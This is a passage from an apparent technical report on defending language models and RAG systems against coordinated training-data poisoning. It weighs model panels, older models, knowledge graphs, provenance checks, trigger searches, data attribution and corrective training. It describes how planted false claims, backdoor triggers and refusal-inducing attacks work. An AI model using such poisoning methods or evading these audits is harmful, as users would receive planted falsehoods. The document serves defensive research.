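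Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. A defender who chooses the best available model as a second opinion may therefore get one that tends to repeat the first model's mistakes. Models sold under different brands can also be closely alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

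Adding many more models doesn't remove the problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. A few of these cases could be mistakes in the answer key, but a defence that relied on the models' agreement couldn't distinguish those from errors the models share.

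### How many opinions a group of models is worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much information a group of correlated opinions contains. Suppose each of *n* models is wrong with probability *p*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors of any two. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of the average vote:

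variance = *p*(1 − *p*) · [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*

With unrelated errors, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*. The correlated group is therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent models:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Five models with *ρ* = 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent opinions. Ten count as about 1.6, and no number of models can count as more than 1 / *ρ*, or about 1.7.

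Correlation also makes shared mistakes much more common. If two models are each wrong with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When each is wrong on 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions, both are wrong on 1 per cent if their errors are uncorrelated, but on 6.4 per cent if *ρ* is 0.6.

Most measurements of *ρ* come from panels of language models that grade or label text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If the models had erred independently, there would have been fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, it was right 90.9 per cent of the time.

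Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked panels of models which of two responses was better. The panels included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies and were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

The table adds results from three other papers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to check product labels for online shops, *RoPoLL* (2026) studied panels that score responses, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models vote on how to classify software.

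| Source | Group | Mean correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading commercial models and five open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
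| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | Five models | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| *RoPoLL* | 13 models, three datasets | 0.49–0.71 | At most 1.4–2.0 |

It is unclear how much it helps to use models from different developers. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, where the correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

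They found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between leading commercial models and small open ones. But the small models were right only 66 per cent of the time on average, so they are less useful as a check. A vote of all 11 models was right on 91.5 per cent of items, while a vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93.3 per cent.

A defender could also choose a second model by how differently it writes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to measure how much structure the writing of 38 models shared. They compared this with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The pairs that wrote most differently had 48 per cent less excess shared error than the most similar pairs, but they still shared more errors than chance would produce. They did not test whether choosing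 models this way makes a group more reliable.

All these figures describe ordinary mistakes. A planted claim could make models agree on one falsehood without changing their errors elsewhere, so a low average correlation is only weak evidence that they don't share a planted falsehood. Similarly, when Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors in part of a panel, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

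The value of the second model's agreement on the Yangtze claim depends on the chance that it learned the planted text too. At the invented rates used earlier for a single model, its agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16 if it cannot have learned that text, but by only 1.7 if there is an even chance that it did. Disagreement is more useful, because two models that name different rivers can't both be right, which gives the defence a reason to look for other evidence.

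### A model trained before the claim appeared

A model cannot learn from text that didn't exist when its developer collected the training data. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. If the claim about the Yangtze first appeared in August 2026, that model cannot have learned it, even if the attacker later got it into every new training set. An older model from the same company can therefore be a better check than a new one from a competitor.

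The older model is already trained, but somebody has to keep it running. Companies retire models they host, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 Mini. A defender can keep using a downloaded open model, although one with 405 billion parameters needs expensive hardware. The defender must also leave search turned off and avoid updating the model with newer text, since search results or newer text could contain the planted claim.

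The model's training cutoff has to come before the claim first appeared. That may be much earlier than the date on the retrieved page, because an attacker could publish the training text years before the page meant for live search. For instance, Llama 3.1 405B would be a poor check on the story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, because it can recite RT's article from January 2023. An older model would not have been trained on that article, but it would probably have less knowledge of other subjects and might have learned the same story from earlier propaganda.

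### A model trained only on selected text

A developer could train a checking model only on reference works, textbooks and journals whose editors review what they publish. An attacker would then have to get the false claim past an editor, which is harder than posting a page or a comment. Automatic filters for web text don't provide the same protection because they mostly score quality and rarely check facts.

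The main drawback is limited coverage. English Wikipedia has only enough text for a model with about 325 million parameters under the Chinchilla rule, and models that small recall far fewer facts than large ones. A developer could train a larger model by repeating the text or paying to license more, but the model would still lack any fact that the collection doesn't contain.

Licensed text isn't necessarily reliable. OpenAI's agreement with Reddit, for instance, doesn't make strangers' posts accurate. A well-timed edit can end up in a Wikipedia snapshot despite the site's editors. Fine-tuning an ordinary model on trusted books doesn't produce an independent source, because the weights may retain what the model learned from the web in pretraining. The same problem arises if another language model writes or rewrites the training text.

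A trusted collection may be more useful as something to search than as training data. The defence could look up the rivers in a geographical reference work and compare the entry with the retrieved page. This would require no training and would show the user where the answer came from. The collection's coverage would still be limited, and the publisher would have to keep it secure and up to date.

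### A maintained knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as "Nile, has length, 6,650 kilometres". To check a sentence, software extracts its claim, matches the names to entries in the graph and looks for the stated relationship. Given the lengths of two rivers, an ordinary program can work out which is longer without relying on a model's memory.

Alber, Yang and colleagues, whose experiment with medical misinformation appears in an earlier section, also tested a defence that used a biomedical knowledge graph to screen what the poisoned models wrote. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content (its recall), and 81.3 per cent of its warnings were correct (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 85.7 per cent.

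The three figures don't quite fit together. The F1 score of a check with precision *P* and recall *R* is:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A recall of 91.9 per cent and an F1 score of 85.7 per cent imply a precision of 80.3 per cent, so 81.3 may be a misprint. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, describes the test as a simulation in which the check ran in nearly real time. Precision can be much higher in a simulation than in daily use, because it depends on how common harmful content is. If half of the tested passages were harmful, the reported figures would mean that the check wrongly flagged about 22 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only one passage in 100 were harmful in daily use, about 96 of every 100 warnings would be false alarms. The system could still use a warning as a reason to look further, but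 could not discard every flagged passage.

Some of the errors probably come from gaps in the graph. A check that flags every relationship missing from the graph will flag new discoveries along with falsehoods, while one that flags only direct contradictions will miss invented claims on subjects the graph doesn't cover. People who know the field also have to keep updating the graph. Medicine suits this method because many of its important claims link a drug to a disease, which a graph can store easily. A claim about why a minister resigned would be much harder to store and match.

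An attacker can also poison the graph itself. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied graphs that software builds from the medical literature. They developed a language model that writes a false abstract promoting a chosen drug for a chosen disease, so that a graph built from that abstract and millions of real papers would link the two. General-purpose graphs can have the same weakness. DBpedia does, because it takes its facts from Wikipedia snapshots. A graph is more independent if experts approve each change and the operator keeps earlier versions.

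### When and where a claim first appeared

Investigating a claim's provenance means finding out when and where it first appeared, and which later sources copied it. For the Yangtze claim, a defence could proceed as follows:

1. It finds the pages that make the claim and looks for the earliest copy of each in public archives.
2. It groups pages that share wording, cite the same source or belong to the same owner.
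3. It counts each group as one source, however many pages the group contains.

If the search returns 20 pages and 18 of them copied the same article, the defence counts at most three sources. The effective-number formula likewise counts perfectly correlated pages as a single opinion. Counting copies together would help against networks such as the connected sites of the Foundation to Battle Injustice.

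The date is useful for a settled fact. Geographers have published the lengths of the Nile and the Yangtze for generations, so a reversal that first appears on an unknown site in August 2026 deserves suspicion. The defender can also use the date to work out how old a model has to be to serve as a check.

Finding out when a page was first published is difficult, because a dishonest publisher can put any date on it. An archived copy proves that the page existed by a certain day, but the page may have gone online long before. Common Crawl takes only a sample of each site, so its earliest copy can be months late. Software can also miss copying if a language model has reworded each page.

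A claim with a single origin can still be true. Many accurate news stories come from one press release, and scientific results usually begin with one paper. Provenance shows how many sources a claim has, but somebody still has to judge whether they are reliable.

Provenance controls are uncommon in RAG research. Xu and colleagues list D-RAG as a defence that applies them to the document collection. They recommend these controls along with checks on which documents may enter the collection. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) advises hospitals to check the provenance of retrieved content and test a model's answers against biomedical knowledge bases.

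### Settled facts and recent events

An older model is most useful on the Yangtze claim when the poisoning of the newer model has succeeded. The newer model and the planted page both give the Yangtze as the answer, but the older model gives the Nile. River lengths hardly change in three years, so recency is no reason to prefer the newer model's answer. The defence can keep the honest pages that a strict prior-based check would have discarded, and look up the lengths in a reference work or knowledge graph.

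Suppose a page reports that a ferry company on the Yangtze stopped running in September 2026. A model with a 2023 cutoff may know that the company existed, but it will give the same answer whether the report is true or false. The likelihood ratio for that answer is 1, so it provides no evidence. A system that trusted the older model would reject the report even if it were true, and users turn to live search largely for recent information.

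Textbooks and most knowledge graphs are also updated too slowly to check the ferry report, and a newer model from another company may have been trained before September too. A more promising approach is to check provenance by looking for a notice on the ferry company's site, a change in the timetable or a report by a journalist who went to the pier. These sources are independent if each source's author learned of the closure separately, but not if they all repeated the first page.

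An attacker can weaken the older model's evidence by presenting the planted claim as newer information. A planted page could imitate CorruptRAG's false updates and say that a 2026 survey found the Yangtze to be longer after all. The older model can't show whether the survey took place, so the defence would have to look for evidence of it, such as a publication by the institution that supposedly carried it out.

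A system could therefore sort questions before choosing a check. For facts that rarely change, it could consult an older model and a reference collection. For recent events, it would examine the sources and ignore what any model learned about the outcome in training. It will misclassify some questions, particularly when the attacker presents an old falsehood as news. Researchers do not appear to have tested this combination, or to have used older models or models trained on selected text as a defence against coordinated poisoning.

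### When there is no independent source

For some questions, a defence will find no knowledge independent of the poison. The only pages about a small company may come from one network, and every available model may have learned about the company from those pages. Agreement among the models should then leave the system's confidence unchanged. If the system counted each agreement as new evidence, five models repeating one planted page could make a doubtful claim look almost certain.

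The system should tell the user what it found. If the sources disagree, it can present both claims with their sources. If every source repeats one original, it can report that the claim has only one source and that it found no independent confirmation. When a mistake could cause serious harm, as with a drug dose, it should not present the claim as fact and should refer the user to a pharmacist or an official reference.

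If the system attaches a warning to every answer that lacks independent confirmation, however, users may soon ignore the warnings. An attacker could also exploit this caution by publishing false pages to create a disagreement about something well established. Xu and colleagues treat making a system refuse legitimate questions as one of the main aims of attacks on RAG. An attacker who couldn't make an assistant name the Yangtze might settle for making it say that sources disagree. A system should therefore weigh the sources before it reports a dispute, so that it doesn't treat the length of the Nile as an open question because one new website contradicts every atlas.

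## Detecting and removing a planted claim after training

A developer who suspects that a model has learned a planted claim has to find the claim before repairing the model. With a backdoor, the developer can at least search for the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) added about 24,000 candidate tokens to test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. The researchers had made sure the trigger was among the candidates, so a real search would be harder.

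One attack by Hughes and colleagues used no trigger word. The model wrote negatively about a certain public figure whenever a prompt concerned him, and they point out that a defender who didn't already suspect that target would not find the attack. A planted claim about two rivers poses the same problem, because the auditor has to think to ask about those rivers.

General exams are unlikely to test for a planted claim. In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left. The model preferred the false answer on all 12 of their own questions about the spleen's position. But on MMLU, a standard exam with 14,042 questions, it answered both questions about the spleen's location correctly. Its total score was only 0.2 percentage points below that of a model trained on matching true documents.

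### Facts and the decisions built on them

Auditors usually test for a planted claim by asking about it directly. Tian and Rizoiu built a guessing game about capital cities to find out whether a model's answer to a direct question predicts how it uses the fact. Eight cards each show a city, and one of the cities is the capital of a given country. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the seven answers, so only the model's answers can change the choice.

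Eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, were trained on 1,000 false statements about each target country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Matching copies were trained on true statements instead. In direct tests, the poisoned models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. But in the game, the false capital was chosen only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with the matching copies.

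The game's design accounts for part of this gap. The true and false capitals have different answers on four of the seven questions, and the false one can win only if at least three of those answers favour it, or two in a tie. On individual questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false one 42 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for unpoisoned models.

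The poisoned models also made more mistakes of other kinds. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, chose the right card 61.7 per cent of the time, compared with 88.1 per cent for its matching copy. Choices of the false capital account for only 10.3 points of that 26.4-point drop. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the rule can select a third city. An auditor who counted only the planted answer would miss these errors.

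The false statements sometimes changed a model's decisions even when it passed the direct test. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of 18 in the next smallest. A pass-or-fail test does not show how far the true capital's lead has shrunk. In the smallest model, the average lead in these cases fell from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, which left the true capital only about 1.2 times as probable per token as the false one.

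The experiment used large doses of false statements. At 1,000 per country, they made up about 35 per cent of the small models' training text, far more than someone publishing web pages could supply. The experiment shows that a model's answers and decisions can be inconsistent, but not how often this would happen after an attack through the web.

### The story without the number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences, and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

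The researchers trained three copies of a small Qwen model on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76 per cent of the training text. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They then asked each copy for 12 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Copies trained on the false posts said people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected training and 1 of 36 after neutral training. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that never mentioned arson. The number varied widely among the three copies trained on the false posts, from 2 to 8 answers out of 12.

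Only seven of the 15 answers gave the planted figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so an audit that searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts. To separate the number from the story, the researchers wrote four versions of the passages and collected 12 answers for each.

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
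|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 24 | Charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 58% | 0% |
| 183 | Charged | 0% | 42% |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 67% | 42% |

The models learned the number and the accusation separately. An auditor therefore has to ask open questions and check each statement in the reply, which takes much longer than looking for one wrong figure.

### What corrective training repairs

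Once a developer knows the false claim, the easiest repair is to train the model further on the truth. Training on other subjects doesn't reliably help. Ordinary post-training weakened some planted preferences in earlier experiments, but when Tian and Rizoiu continued training on text that left out the target countries, false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on true statements repaired the direct answers. In one experiment, the poisoning had replaced every true statement about the target countries with a false one. After 2,048 corrective training steps, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96 per cent of comparisons. But they chose the right card in only 10.8 per cent of games, slightly worse than guessing. Unpoisoned models that received the same correction scored 88.4 per cent.

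The paper concludes that correction restores the fact but not the decisions built on it. But its appendix shows that the poisoned models had scored between 81 and 94 per cent in the game before the correction, so the corrective training seems to have broken an ability that the poisoning had left mostly intact. The wrong choices were rarely the planted capital, which came up in 25 of 825 games. Three training runs of one small model are too few to show how common this damage is.

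A second experiment kept true statements alongside the false ones. This is closer to coordinated poisoning, because an attacker on the web can add false pages but can't remove the true ones. Correction brought the models to 98.8 per cent on the direct comparisons, but game accuracy fell from 88.8 to 82.7 per cent. Some unpoisoned models also did worse after this correction, so the poisoning may not explain the drop.

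The corrected models were still more likely than unpoisoned ones to use the false capital when the researchers told them to. They chose it in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 of 165 for unpoisoned models with the same correction. This suggests that a corrected model may be easier to mislead again through retrieval, although a retrieved page is not an instruction.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

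If developers could trace a false answer to the training documents it came from, they could remove those documents before the next training run. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that traces answers by exact matching for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that, starting from each word of an answer, the software finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the training data, then discards matches that lie inside longer ones. It then shows the documents that contain the remaining matches. Any company could run such a tool on its own model, but outsiders can't without the training data.

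Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on program code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool ranked the true source much lower than another method did. A match also doesn't show that the model learned the claim from that document, because a page debunking a falsehood may quote it word for word.

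Influence methods try to measure what a document taught. They estimate how much training on document *d* reduced the model's error on answer *q*:

influence(*d*, *q*) ≈ ∇*L*(*q*) · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*)

Here *L* is again the model's error and ∇*L* is its gradient. The factor *H*⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the training error. A document scores high if learning it and learning the answer push the weights in the same direction.

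Planted claims are hard to trace with data attribution methods because an attacker repeats the claim in many documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one. One method, TRAK, found about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10 per cent when each appeared in 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

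Yu and colleagues traced the failure partly to the standard measure of error. If the model gives a token the probability *p*, that token's contribution to the gradient contains the factor 1 − *p*, so the better a model has learned a claim, the smaller the gradient from the words that state it. When they removed this factor and scored each document by its strongest few tokens, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. The tests used invented facts and small collections, so it is unclear how well this would work on trillions of tokens.

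In *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026), nine models learned 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles. The researchers' best method ranked the right source in its top ten 52 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the best ordinary search method. But *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that keyword search was better than influence methods at locating documents that state a fact in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. A developer who already knows the false claim may therefore do best to search the training data for it and read the results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns against relying on one kind of method, partly because someone acting in bad faith could pick the one that gives a convenient answer.

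Developers could also tag the training data before they train. *DebugLM* (2026) does this so that the model learns to name the dataset behind an answer. The tags could show whether an answer came from a licensed reference work or a web crawl, but they would not identify one poisoned page within the crawl.

### Reading the model's internal states

Probes like those of Slocum and colleagues need a list of statements to test, so they can't discover an unsuspected claim either. Averaging over such a list can also hide the effect of a planted claim. Churina and colleagues measured their models' preference for true answers across layers. When 10 per cent of the passages were false, the average looked normal even though the preference had reversed on some questions.

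Comparing a model before and after an update may reveal a change even if there is no list of suspected claims to check. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions and looks for meaningful differences in their internal states. It detected harmful behaviour learned from fine-tuning data when as little as 1 per cent of the data was poisoned. Parekh did not test it on false facts, and an update that teaches a model thousands of true new facts would also change its internal states. If the model learned the claim in its original pretraining, there may be no unpoisoned version to compare it with.

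### Harmless canaries

In the usual sense, a canary is a harmless, recognisable piece of text that someone plants to see where it turns up. Parekh's method doesn't use canaries of this kind, despite its name. Invented facts that a developer adds directly to the training data can only test what happens from training onwards. Publishing them on web pages would also test the crawl and the filters. This would measure how exposed the developer's own pipeline is and show at which stage most planted text disappears, but it would not detect anyone else's planted claim.

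The number of canaries needed depends on the inclusion probability *P*. For a 95 per cent chance that at least one survives, the developer needs:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *P*)

Graf and colleagues estimated a survival rate of 0.13 per cent for crawled pages in general, at which the developer would need about 2,300 pages. For crawled pages that have comments, their figures imply a rate of about 4 per cent, so roughly 75 comments would be enough. The formula assumes that each canary survives independently, so the developer would have to spread the canaries over many sites.

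No published study appears to have done this on the live web. The closest is the simulation in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Live canaries could also enter other companies' training data, so whoever plants them should use only a few, make them obviously fictional and record them where other developers can check.

### Does only retraining work?

DFRLab calls full retraining the only fix for a model that has learned propaganda, while *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* says more cautiously that repair may require retraining from scratch. DFRLab is wrong about the model's direct answers, which corrective training can fix. It may still be right about removing every effect of the poison, because no method short of full retraining has been shown to do that reliably.

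Knowledge editing, which alters particular facts in the weights, might take less compute. Tian and Rizoiu mention two such methods, ROME and MEMIT, but did not test them. The false claims that Slocum and colleagues inserted by editing mostly failed to affect practical tasks, and a true fact inserted the same way might also have little effect on them. The edited model could then answer questions correctly while the planted claim still affected its decisions.

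Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain documents. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", cites tests in which the methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoned examples, even when given exactly those examples. In practice, a developer would probably find only some of the poison. *Potion* (2024) studies that situation in classifiers. It reports that in an earlier test, two leading methods failed and a third had limited success but badly damaged the model.

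Retraining without the poisoned documents removes their influence, but it also depends on finding them. If a developer deletes only half of them and trains again, the new model may learn the claim from the rest.

A developer may not have to retrain the model from the beginning. If the planted documents entered only in midtraining or in a later update, the developer can return to a copy saved before that stage and repeat the rest with cleaned data. This saves little training when the documents are spread at random through pretraining. With *m* planted documents, the first appears on average after 1/(*m* + 1) of the run, so with 5,000 of them hardly any saved copy would be free of them. A copy saved a tenth of the way through would have been trained on about 500, perhaps too few to matter, but the developer would still have to repeat nine-tenths of the training.

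### Auditing the model as a judge

A model that passes a factual audit may still fail to distinguish true retrieved pages from false ones. After correction, the models in the replacement experiment could nearly always identify the true capital, but in the game they answered "true" to 50.1 per cent of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0 per cent of those where it was not. A model that assessed retrieved pages this way would accept false ones almost as often as true ones. This is an inference from a similar task, since Tian and Rizoiu did not test retrieval.

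Corrective training might be enough to repair TrustRAG's comparison with memory, which resembles a direct question. It may not be enough to repair Astute RAG's choice between sources, which is closer to a decision. The game's seven questions leave room for a mistake, but in either defence one wrong judgement may be enough to discard a genuine page.

Developers should therefore test the model on the job it will do. They could give it true and false pages about the suspected claim, in varied wording, and calculate:

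*J* = P(accept | true page) − P(accept | false page)

The score is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose answers don't depend on the truth. The game answers above give a score of 0.011. Giving the same pages to a model trained before the claim appeared would show whether a low score comes from the poisoning or from pages that are hard to judge.

Accurate documents can help a poisoned model if they are included in its prompt. When Tian and Rizoiu's prompts included the correct distinction between charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on false posts claimed that people had been arrested for arson, but three still gave a wrong number of charges.
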